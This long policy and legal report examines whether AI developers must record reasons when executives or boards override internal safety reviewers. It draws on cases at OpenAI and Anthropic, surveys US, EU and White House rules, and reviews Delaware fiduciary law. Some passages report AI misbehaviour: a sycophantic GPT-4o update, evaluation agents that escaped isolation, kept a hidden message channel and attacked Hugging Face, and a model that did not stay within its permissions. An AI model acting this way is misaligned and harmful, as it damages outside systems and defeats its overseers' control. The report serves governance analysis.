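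This account is closer to a complete override record than anything else OpenAI has released about a disagreement of this kind. It sets out what the testers thought, what the company chose and why. It is less useful than it could be because OpenAI wrote it after the update had failed, when the company already knew which evidence had been misleading, and attributed the decision to "we" without naming an executive or a team. The account also describes no role for the board in the decision, which isn't surprising, because sycophancy is not one of the dangerous capabilities that OpenAI's framework tracks and the company regarded this as a routine update.

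The testers' doubts were also vague, and a company cannot stop a release every time someone has a bad feeling about it. A two-sentence note made at the time could have recorded that some experts disliked the model's behaviour and that the company gave more weight to the user data. The person signing it might or might not have hesitated over the second point.

### A withdrawn pledge and a disputed launch in February 2026

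Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

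Anthropic changed its policy before anyone had to break it. An executive who carried on with inadequate safeguards while a rival was close behind would have broken a public promise under the old policy, but not under the new one. Anthropic can defend the change, since a pause by one careful company may do little good if less careful ones overtake it. Outsiders can compare the two versions because Anthropic publishes its policy, but they can't tell from the texts alone whether its safety staff supported the revision.

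In the same month, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim. Not For Private Gain cites the episode as one reason to question whether OpenAI follows its own framework. The campaign's account does not suggest that reviewers had opposed the release, so the episode is weak evidence of an override. But the watchdog could argue that OpenAI had broken a commitment, because the commitment was still in force. Anthropic has stopped promising a pause, so its critics can no longer make that argument about one.

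### The SSC's two requests for delay

The best evidence that OpenAI's SSC has used its influence comes from its chair, Zico Kolter. He testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee's questions or requests for data had ended up delaying a release on many other occasions, and that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

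The campaign Not For Private Gain, which quotes the trial transcript, sees this as encouraging evidence that OpenAI is honouring the committee's power to halt releases. It adds that it lacks details about when and why the committee acted.

The missing dates matter because the committee existed before the restructuring of October 2025. If both requests came before then, they are not evidence of how the committee has used the powers that the attorneys general secured. Kolter's testimony also leaves open what the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), OpenAI's internal reviewers, had recommended. If the SAG had cleared the two models, the directors overrode their reviewers in favour of caution. If it had wanted more time and the executives had not, the directors were supporting their reviewers against management.

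His phrase "sort of formally" is hard to interpret too. A formal request ought to leave a record, such as a document or a vote, but a delay caused by a request for more data may leave only an email, even if the directors asked for the data because they disliked what they had seen. If the committee exerts most of its influence through such requests, a count of formal decisions will understate that influence.

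The absence of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that the committee asked for delays only when they would do little to disrupt the company. Kolter had some reason to present the committee as effective, because he was testifying about a company he helps oversee, in a trial where its conduct was at issue. But he was also under oath and gave a specific number. His account, though limited, is probably accurate. The public has learned of the two delays only because a lawyer happened to ask.

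### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 followed about two months of smaller warnings inside OpenAI. The company was testing its models' hacking abilities, using many AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) in environments meant to isolate them from one another and the internet. Not For Private Gain assembled the sequence of events from OpenAI's technical report, a talk by its researchers and press coverage.

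| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages on an improvised board | A team noticed some of this in May but did not understand its significance |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation | They advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | Staff repaired it, which happened to erase the message board |
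| 7 July | The agents had found another way to communicate within about three days | Staff resumed the cyber evaluations |
| Mid-July | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend | OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible |

Hugging Face had by then disclosed the attack publicly and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI had monitoring tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it acknowledged that the tools "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

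Not For Private Gain argues that these details strongly suggest the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. That argument is more convincing for July than for May. An odd pattern of messages can look harmless at the time, and the campaign was writing with hindsight. By 4 July, however, agents had disrupted a real internal system, and someone should have had to explain why it was safe for OpenAI to restart the tests three days later.

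It is less clear that anyone was overridden. The responders who examined the activity in June advised against stopping the evaluation, so the people who let it continue were following their advice. Unless other staff objected, a duty to record overrides would have produced no record. The advice must have survived in some form, since OpenAI later reported its date and wording.

The campaign also does not identify the decision-makers, whom it describes only as OpenAI employees. It could not establish whether the SSC took part in any of the decisions. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, which is a sensible job for it, but this work began after the damage had occurred.

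At least three things could explain why the committee apparently played no role beforehand, and each would call for a different remedy. Staff may have thought the warnings too minor to send to directors. They may have told the committee, which then did nothing. Or OpenAI may have had no procedure for reporting a failed test environment to a committee that mainly reviews releases.

Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained access to other organisations' systems during testing, but the campaign attributes both incidents to configuration errors involving an outside vendor. OpenAI's case differs because its staff had noticed related problems in time to act on them.

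### Astra and the pause

OpenAI became more cautious after the attack, but it restarted its largest training run on 28 August and designated Astra as having critical cyber capabilities on 1 September, both before it published the rewritten Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI was improvising protections it should have defined in advance. The protections may still have been good, but reviewers had no published standard to judge them by.

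Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters article from September 2026. This looks like safety review working as intended. If the testers recommended the delay and the executives agreed, there was no override. If the executives wanted to proceed and the SSC stopped them, it would be the most important known use of the committee's powers. Altman may equally have made the decision himself before it reached a committee.

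OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September. At the end of October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to continue the pause until independent oversight exists, and to protect whistleblowers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the members were also pressing the company about safety researchers it had fired. Their letter doesn't establish that these researchers were fired for raising concerns, but if colleagues believe they were, reviewers may become less willing to put objections in writing.

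### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Executives and reviewers at these companies presumably disagree fairly often, as in any organisation that makes difficult technical judgements. Outsiders hear about very few of these disagreements, and they usually do so because something else has gone wrong.

The India test became public because a former employee talked. Murati and Kolter gave their accounts because Musk sued. OpenAI explained the April 2025 update after users complained, and it investigated the Hugging Face warnings after another company reported a crime. If an executive had rejected a reviewer's advice in 2024, the model had caused no visible harm, and everyone involved had stayed on good terms, the public would probably never have heard of it.

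It is risky to draw conclusions from the known cases about how often overrides happen or turn out badly. Cases that end in harm are more likely to become public, which makes overrides look worse than they may be on average. Companies also have a reason to publicise their caution, so delays such as the one for GPT-6.1 Astra may be over-represented among the cases that turned out well. A serious override whose effects have not yet appeared would be missing.

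Comparisons between companies are just as weak. Most of these cases involve OpenAI, and none involve Google or xAI. OpenAI may have had more conflict over safety than its rivals, but its disagreements also became public through a boardroom crisis, a jury trial and several former employees who spoke out. A developer that had the same disagreements but kept them private would appear to have fewer.

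The gaps within each case are more informative. The reviewers' advice is often missing from the public record, as with the two GPT-4 features that lacked approval and the two models that the SSC delayed. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI has disclosed the advice and the reasons, but not who made the decision. For the Hugging Face tests, it has disclosed some of the advice, but outsiders still don't know what the directors heard. Some of this information may exist in company files. Toner's check on the GPT-4 approvals suggests that a board can use even a basic record to correct its understanding, if a director knows to ask for it.

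## Does any law or commitment oblige directors to record reasons for an override?

None of California's frontier AI law, the European Union's code of practice and the White House accord of September 2026 obliges directors to record why they overrode safety review. The European code comes closest. A developer that signs it must explain in writing why a model's risks are acceptable and how it decided to go ahead, but need not mention that its own reviewers disagreed. Newer state laws and the bills before Congress mostly deal with audits, testing and incident reports.

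Depending on the rule, a company may need to have a process for making safety decisions, publish it, follow it, keep records of what it did, or justify a decision to proceed. An override record goes further than all of these because it has to give reasons for rejecting the reviewers' advice.

The rules can be compared using the earlier example of the biology model whose reviewers advised against release. In this hypothetical case, the chief executive releases it anyway, and the directors see the advice and approve the release.

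### What California requires a developer to write

California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier safety framework.

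The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. These include how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and which governance practices it uses to make sure staff carry out the framework. The law doesn't prescribe what those practices should be. A company could leave the final decision to its chief executive, as OpenAI does, or require a board vote, and it doesn't have to say what happens when executives and reviewers disagree.

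When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe the other steps it took under its framework. For the biology model, it would have to summarise the test results. The reviewers' advice against release would appear only if the company treated it as part of the assessment, and the law doesn't require the chief executive's reasons.

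The summaries also cover only "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. OpenAI's decision to release the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts would almost certainly fall outside this definition.

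A company does not need to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Instead, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. These summaries are confidential. The company normally has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The report form covers the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. It does not cover whether anyone had warned the company beforehand or who decided to carry on.

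SB 53 does require companies to give reasons in two situations. A company that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's promise to log changes to its governance framework within 30 days therefore largely matches what California already requires.

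The second rule helps when companies change a limit before anyone has to break it, but it lets them release a model before explaining the change. A developer could loosen its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new limits on 5 March, and publicly explain the change on 31 March. That explanation might not mention the model that prompted the change.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The developer would probably break this rule by announcing that its reviewers had endorsed the biology model. It would be harder to build a case against a developer that announced the release without mentioning its reviewers.

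### When breaking a company policy breaks California law

SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework enforceable. If the developer fails to comply with its framework, California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can bring that claim, so the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex could publicise its complaint but could not seek the penalty.

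Whether an override is a breach depends on what the company promised. Take three versions of the framework that might have applied to the biology model:

- The framework says that reviewers advise and the chief executive decides. The chief executive has followed it, so the override is lawful under this provision.
- The framework says that the company will not release a model until its safeguards meet a stated standard. If the safeguards fall short, the release is a breach, whether or not anyone wrote down a reason.
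- The framework says that an executive who rejects the reviewers' advice must record why. The release may be lawful, but a failure to write the record is a breach.

The third version shows how a duty to keep override records could arise in California without new legislation. If a company promised in its framework to keep them, the attorney general could enforce that promise. But the same provision gives companies a reason not to make the promise. A developer's lawyer would probably prefer "leadership will consider the advisory group's recommendation" to a specific commitment that the company might fail to meet.

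OpenAI's promise to document the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning is in its older Preparedness Framework, but the company wrote its newer Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements. If only the newer document counts under SB 53, OpenAI could break the promise without breaking the law. The attorney general could reply that both documents fit the statute's broad definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. That seems a reasonable reading, but a company that keeps its voluntary promises in a separate document could still argue that SB 53 does not cover them.

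The $1 million penalty is also small. It equals 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies the law covers, those with revenue of $500 million, and is trivial for OpenAI or Google. The embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably worry them more.

The company pays the penalty, not the executive who approved the release or the directors who allowed it. SB 53 mentions directors only in its whistleblower provisions. A breach could still matter to directors personally, because corporate law has separate rules about boards that ignore legal violations.

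### New York, Illinois and the rules for auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's approach. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Penalties, again imposed on the company, can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

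The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that prohibition after negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. The prohibition would not have obliged directors to record their reasons, but it would have given them a strong motive to do so, since the company might later have had to show why it thought the risk was reasonable.

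Illinois has added safety audits through SB 315. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the audits as part of a wave of state lawmaking prompted partly by concern about AI safety, especially recent breaches by AI agents. An audit could reveal an override if the auditor examines how the company made its decisions as well as whether its tests work. An auditor who asked for both the reviewers' report on the biology model and the model's release approval would see that the two disagreed.

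The auditor might still have nothing to criticise, because the release complied with the company's framework if that framework lets the chief executive reject advice. If the chief executive explained the decision only in conversation, the auditor would have to interview the people involved months later, when they would know how the release had turned out.

Two new Californian laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. This addresses the risk that a developer will hire a firm without the skill or independence to find problems. Better auditors may also press companies to keep better records, but validating auditors does not itself determine what a board must put in its minutes.

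### The European code and reasons for going ahead

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks that could seriously affect the public on a large scale. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code with a chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

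The chapter covers boards in more detail than the American state laws do. Signatories must allocate responsibility for systemic risk across the organisation, including who oversees the company's risk work, who manages particular risks, and who checks that the process is adequate. A company can give the oversight role to a committee of its board or to another suitably independent body. The executives who manage the risks should therefore not be the only people overseeing that work.

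A signatory must also set criteria in advance for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. It may proceed with development, release or use only if it determines that they are. It then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. In the report, the signatory must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders' input informed the decision.

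For the biology model, the code would require a much fuller document than SB 53 would. The chief executive could not acknowledge that the safeguards were too weak and release the model anyway, because the code doesn't allow a signatory to proceed with unacceptable risks. Someone would have to conclude that the risks were acceptable after all and defend that conclusion in writing.

But the code lets the company decide who reaches that conclusion. It could be the chief executive, and the report could truthfully state that "the chief executive made the decision after considering the internal review". An official reading this sentence would not learn that the review had advised against release. The code specifically requires the report to cover input from outside the company, but does not require it to cover internal dissent.

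The AI Office could ask signatories about an override. They have to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation so that they can show the office how they followed the code. If the office supervises strictly, these records might come close to an override record. Otherwise, a company could reasonably argue that it had recorded the decision and had no duty to record the debate that preceded it.

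The code also encourages companies to let staff challenge decisions about systemic risk, but the chief executive does not have to give a written answer to a reviewer who objects to the release. If directors blocked a model that reviewers had cleared, the requirement to justify proceeding would not apply, so the company might record even less explanation for an override in favour of caution.

The potential fines are far larger than California's. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. The company would again pay the fine, and the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act, not just of the voluntary code.

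### The White House accord and a committee that declines to act

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the term Trump now uses for AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord describes four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

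1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes the problems they identify.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
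4. An independent committee of the board oversees and receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes identified problems.

The fourth layer is the accord's only provision about directors, and as written it gives them a demanding job. The committee has to ensure remediation, so noting a report would not be enough. It is also supposed to hear from the staff who run the controls, who could tell it things that executives might leave out of a briefing.

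Suppose the committee reads the reviewers' finding on the biology model, decides that the risk is small, and lets the release go ahead with no change to the safeguards. It has not ensured remediation, which the accord describes as part of its role. But National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord doesn't prescribe what a committee must do when an auditor identifies a serious problem. The committee does not have to explain its decision or report it to the auditor or the government. The accord has no penalties or supervising federal agency, and it does not require companies to publish the audit reports.

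The accord also doesn't distinguish between fixing a problem and accepting it. Boards often have to consider a risk that staff have reduced but can't remove, and a committee might have good reasons to accept it. Auditors would probably learn more under an accord that openly allowed a committee to accept such a risk, on condition that it recorded its reasons, than under one that assumes the company will fix every problem.

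The auditors might not notice the override either. They assess whether the company's controls are operating as intended, and the controls on the biology model were, since the tests found a weakness and the reviewers reported it. The disagreement came afterwards, so an auditor could give the controls a favourable report even though the chief executive had ignored the finding.

It is debatable how firmly the companies have committed to any of this. The document calls itself a "joint commitment", and Trump described it as "morally binding". But a former official of CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that its language commits the companies to very little. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use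 "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The former official notes that government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, which by law must be verifiable and enforceable.

The companies could still use those meetings to agree on a standard form for recording what a board committee did with an adverse finding, without waiting for Congress. Crowell & Moring warn that meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. But a common form should be easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, because each company could still decide what to release and when.

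### What developers promise in their own frameworks

OpenAI's promises about documentation don't cover an executive's decision to reject the reviewers' advice. Its closest rule about exceptions is a promise to acknowledge publicly any loosening of its requirements in response to a rival. That promise doesn't apply if the chief executive leaves the company's limits unchanged but disagrees with the reviewers about whether a model meets them. The restructuring agreements don't require the company to document such a decision either.

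Anthropic's policy reportedly sends reviewers' feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust along with the approved risk report, so a director could compare the two to see where they differ. As reported, the policy does not require the chief executive to add a paragraph responding to each objection he did not accept. Such a requirement would give Anthropic something very close to an override record.

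Microsoft's 2025 framework has staff send a written assessment and a recommendation on deployment to executives, who decide whether to approve it. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework allows general release of a model that has reached a dangerous capability level only after an appropriate corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Both processes should leave a record of the advice or the approval, but neither company promises to write down its reasons if the decision-makers reject what the staff concluded.

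This may be more an oversight than a deliberate choice. The frameworks mainly describe how a model gets from testing to release when the process works, and the companies may not have thought much about what happens when it breaks down. But they have had several years and several revisions to add a sentence about disagreement, and SB 53 now gives them less reason to add one because it would be enforceable.

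### Bills before Congress

The most relevant federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group of House members introduced on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead Republican sponsor, lists its main requirements as model cards (public descriptions of a model and its testing), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, which vary by the developer's size. The list doesn't include a record of overrides. Crowell & Moring add that the bill's principles include "strong corporate governance", and a requirement to record overrides would fit naturally there.

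The bill does require the government to justify some orders restricting a model. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the lead Democratic sponsor, a cabinet secretary could issue an emergency order restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Congress would receive a copy of every order. A developer that violated this section of the bill could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. It makes sense to require an official to justify a step as drastic as restricting a model, and the same reasoning would support asking a company to explain why it released a model against its own reviewers' advice.

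The bill could also make it harder for states to impose that duty themselves. Trahan's summary says it would bar them from placing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risk from frontier AI. A state law requiring override records might well count as such an obligation. If Congress passed the bill without requiring these records, supporters could lose the option of seeking a requirement in one state first.

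OpenAI supports mandatory independent audits, which it would have to undergo itself, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But an audit requirement alone would face the same difficulty as the one in Illinois if the people who overrode the reviewers had not recorded their reasons.

Other proposals focus on testing or technical control. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want developers to submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems (Benedetto and Lewis, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, 2026).

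Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework would require developers to disclose "material safety and security risks". This might cover an unresolved objection from a developer's own reviewers, depending on how Congress defined "material". But the framework is still an outline, and MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* notes that senators left for their pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

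Crowell & Moring report that in 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission's Investor Advisory Committee recommended requiring public companies to tell investors how their boards oversee AI deployments. Investors might then learn that a developer has a safety committee and how it works, but probably not that the committee approved a particular model over its reviewers' objections.

### The main instruments compared

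| Instrument | Who has the duty | Required record | Who receives it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | A safety framework, with reasons for material changes; summaries of risk assessments | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | Up to $1 million per violation, including for breaching its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | A safety framework; incident reports | The public; the state for incidents | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
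| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | A safety audit | Not given in Crowell & Moring's summary | Not given in Crowell & Moring's summary |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Mainly AI auditors | Validation of auditors | Not given in Crowell & Moring's summary | Not given in Crowell & Moring's summary |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | The developer, if it signs; it must assign oversight to a board, committee or similar body | Why risks are acceptable and how the company decided to proceed; key decisions | The AI Office | None under the code itself; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |
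| White House accord | The developer, voluntarily; a board committee should ensure that it fixes problems | Reports from staff and auditors, but no record of the committee's response | The board committee | None |
| OpenAI's frameworks | The company | The advisory group's reasoning; why risks are acceptable | Mainly internal, with selective publication | None under the frameworks themselves; SB 53's penalty if the promise is in a framework that the law covers |

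## What must directors show a court to justify a decision?

Directors usually don't have to justify a decision to a court. If stockholders sue, a Delaware court starts by presuming that the directors acted properly, and the stockholders have to prove otherwise. Directors have to defend the substance of a decision only in a few situations, mostly conflicts of interest and takeovers. Releasing an AI model against reviewers' advice would rarely be one of them.

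These suits concern the fiduciary duties that directors owe to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of care governs how directors reach a decision, and the duty of loyalty governs whose interests they serve. Someone injured by a model might be able to sue the company under other laws, but generally couldn't sue its directors for breaching these duties.

### The presumption in the directors' favour

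Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's 2006 decision in the Disney litigation, a plaintiff must overcome this presumption by showing that the directors had a personal interest in the outcome, lacked independence, acted in bad faith, made a decision with no rational business purpose, or reached it through a grossly negligent process. Gross negligence is much worse than ordinary carelessness and includes failing to consider important facts that the directors could reasonably have obtained.

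Only the requirement of a rational purpose concerns the merits of a decision, and it is easy to meet. A board has a rational purpose when it releases a model because it expects large revenue and thinks its reviewers have overestimated the danger, even if the reviewers turn out to be right.

The Delaware law firm Ross Aronstam & Moritz explains in *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule* that courts look at how directors reached a decision rather than at its merits. One reason is that judges know less about a business than its directors do and hear the case after the outcome is known. Another is that directors who had to pay for every failed venture would avoid risks that stockholders want them to take.

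The rule doesn't require directors to state their reasons when they vote, and they can explain them later if a lawsuit reaches trial. But two well-known cases with different outcomes show how much a written record can matter.

### Two hours to sell a company

*Smith v. Van Gorkom*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 1985, concerned the sale of Trans Union, a company that made most of its money leasing railcars. Its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, chose a price of $55 a share and proposed it to a buyer, Jay Pritzker, without consulting the board. The shares were trading at about $38. Pritzker demanded an answer within three days, so Van Gorkom called a board meeting for a Saturday and didn't tell most of the directors what it was for.

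Van Gorkom told his senior managers about the offer an hour before the board met. Justice Horsey wrote in the majority opinion that their reaction was "completely negative", except for two who already knew about the offer. Donald Romans, the finance chief, thought the price was too low. His department had valued the company at $55 to $65 a share in a buyout, but Van Gorkom neither read the study nor asked Romans to make it available to the board.

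The directors heard a 20-minute talk from Van Gorkom. The merger agreement arrived too late for them to study, and they had no documents to support the price. They approved the sale after about two hours.

The court found the directors grossly negligent because they had not learned what the company was worth or how Van Gorkom had arrived at $55. Their experience, their knowledge of the company and a price far above the market's did not excuse this. The court said that an outside valuation was not essential, but the directors needed some sound basis for judging the price.

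The directors also relied on what they had learned over the next four months, before stockholders voted on the deal. The court disregarded this when judging the original decision and considered only the information reasonably available that Saturday. By the same reasoning, directors who released a model without reading its test results could not later cite six months of harmless use as proof that they had been well informed. Harm that nobody could have foreseen should not count as proof that directors were careless, either.

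The reviewers in the biology example are in roughly Romans' position. If the chief executive spent 20 minutes describing the model to the board and left out the reviewers' objection, the directors would have approved the release without knowing an important fact. They would be in a much stronger position if they had asked for the reviewers' report, read it and then disagreed with it. *Van Gorkom* therefore gives directors a reason to find out what their experts think without giving them a reason to follow the advice.

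*Smith v. Van Gorkom* has had less effect on directors' liability than its fame suggests. Mitchell (2023), in *Proceduralism*, counts it as the first of three decisions within 18 months that weakened the business judgment rule. But according to H2O's casebook note of the same name, it is the only case in which Delaware courts have made disinterested directors pay damages for a lack of care. Insurance rates for directors rose sharply afterwards, and the legislature acted to protect them. According to the note, a court would be unlikely to impose liability on the same facts today.

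### Disney's thin paperwork

Disney hired the talent agent Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995 and dismissed him after about a year. His contract entitled him to roughly $130 million when he left. Stockholders sued, claiming that the directors had agreed to the contract without understanding what an early dismissal could cost.

The board's compensation committee had met twice about the contract. Its members received a summary of the terms, but no document attached to the minutes estimated the value of the stock options Ovitz would keep, which made up most of the eventual payment. The Delaware Supreme Court said that ideally an expert would have prepared a spreadsheet showing the payout in each foreseeable situation, someone would have explained it to the members, and the committee would have attached it to the minutes. The court thought there would then have been no basis for a lawsuit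 about what the members knew.

The court said the actual record "leaves much to be desired", but the directors still won. Witnesses testified that the committee had seen or heard about spreadsheets with the relevant figures, and one member's notes supported part of this account. Two members couldn't remember whether they had seen the spreadsheets, but the court accepted that their colleagues had told them what they needed to know.

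Directors can therefore win with poor paperwork if a judge believes their testimony. According to H2O's *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation*, the case is the closest that Delaware courts have come since *Van Gorkom* to holding disinterested directors liable in this way. The note also raises the question of whether the two boards really behaved so differently. At least one difference is that Disney's committee had a written summary of the terms, while Trans Union's directors in *Van Gorkom* had only what they heard at the meeting.

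The *Disney* decision also shows that a company's rules determine whose decision a court will examine. Disney's rules assigned approval of the contract to the committee rather than the full board, so the court judged the other directors only on their decision to make Ovitz president. If an AI developer gave its board safety committee the power to approve releases, a court would probably look first at the committee's members. If the rules left releases to the chief executive, the directors might have made no decision for a court to review, and a plaintiff would then have to argue that they had failed to monitor the company.

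The court also explained that bad faith includes "intentional dereliction of duty, a conscious disregard for one's responsibilities", and saw no real difference between this and an earlier phrase about directors who adopt a "we don't care about the risks" attitude. A director who reads that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and votes for release without giving it any thought, comes close to that description. She doesn't if she votes for release because she thinks the reviewers used an unrealistic test, even if she is wrong. A few sentences written at the time would help her prove that this was her reason.

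### Relying on experts, and rejecting them

Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from staff, board committees or outside experts. For an outside expert's report, the protection applies only if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within the expert's competence. In the Disney case, section 141(e) protected committee members who had relied on a pay consultant's analysis, even though he did not attend the meeting.

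The court in *Van Gorkom* limited the protection to "good faith, not blind, reliance", and held that a talk by an executive who had not read the merger agreement didn't count as a report on it. Directors who face a rushed decision without documents have to ask questions. Lawyers disagree about whether the protection should extend to directors with a personal stake in a decision. Uebler argues in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* that it should if they reasonably relied on expert advice.

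Section 141(e) does not address directors who read a report and reject it. On a plain reading, they can't claim the section's protection on the point they rejected, because they didn't rely on the report. But losing this defence doesn't make them liable. They can still invoke the business judgment rule, and having read the report helps them show that they were informed.

Directors may also have relied on someone else's judgment. Suppose the reviewers say that the biology model's safeguards are too weak, and the chief executive sends the board a memo explaining why he thinks they are strong enough. The directors can claim to have relied on the memo, since section 141(e) covers officers' reports. A plaintiff would reply that they could not in good faith trust an executive with no training in biology over specialists who had tested the model. The outcome would probably depend on whether the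 memo dealt with the specialists' objections and whether the directors asked the specialists to respond. If the chief executive only told them that everything was fine, their reliance would look much more like blind reliance.

The section protects members of the board and its committees "in the performance of such member's duties", but does not mention officers, although an officer most often makes the decision. Sam Altman could invoke it for a vote he cast as a director of OpenAI, but probably not for a release he approved as chief executive.

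### Who pays if the directors lose

After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware allowed companies to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation* lets a company's certificate of incorporation remove directors' personal liability for damages. These exculpation provisions are now standard, but they do not cover disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law, or a transaction from which a director improperly benefited.

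At a company with an exculpation provision, directors who approved the biology model after a careless 20-minute discussion would normally pay no damages, even if a court found them grossly negligent. The plaintiff would have to prove something worse, such as that the directors knew they were neglecting their duties. Exculpation covers only damages, so a court could still order the company to stop or undo an action. But an order to withdraw a model may be of little use after people have copied it or used it to cause harm.

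Officers have less protection than directors. A company can excuse them from paying damages in some suits by stockholders, but not in suits by the company itself or in derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf. A derivative suit is the usual way to claim that a bad decision harmed the company, so a chief executive who overrode the reviewers could face damages for gross negligence when the directors who approved the decision could not.

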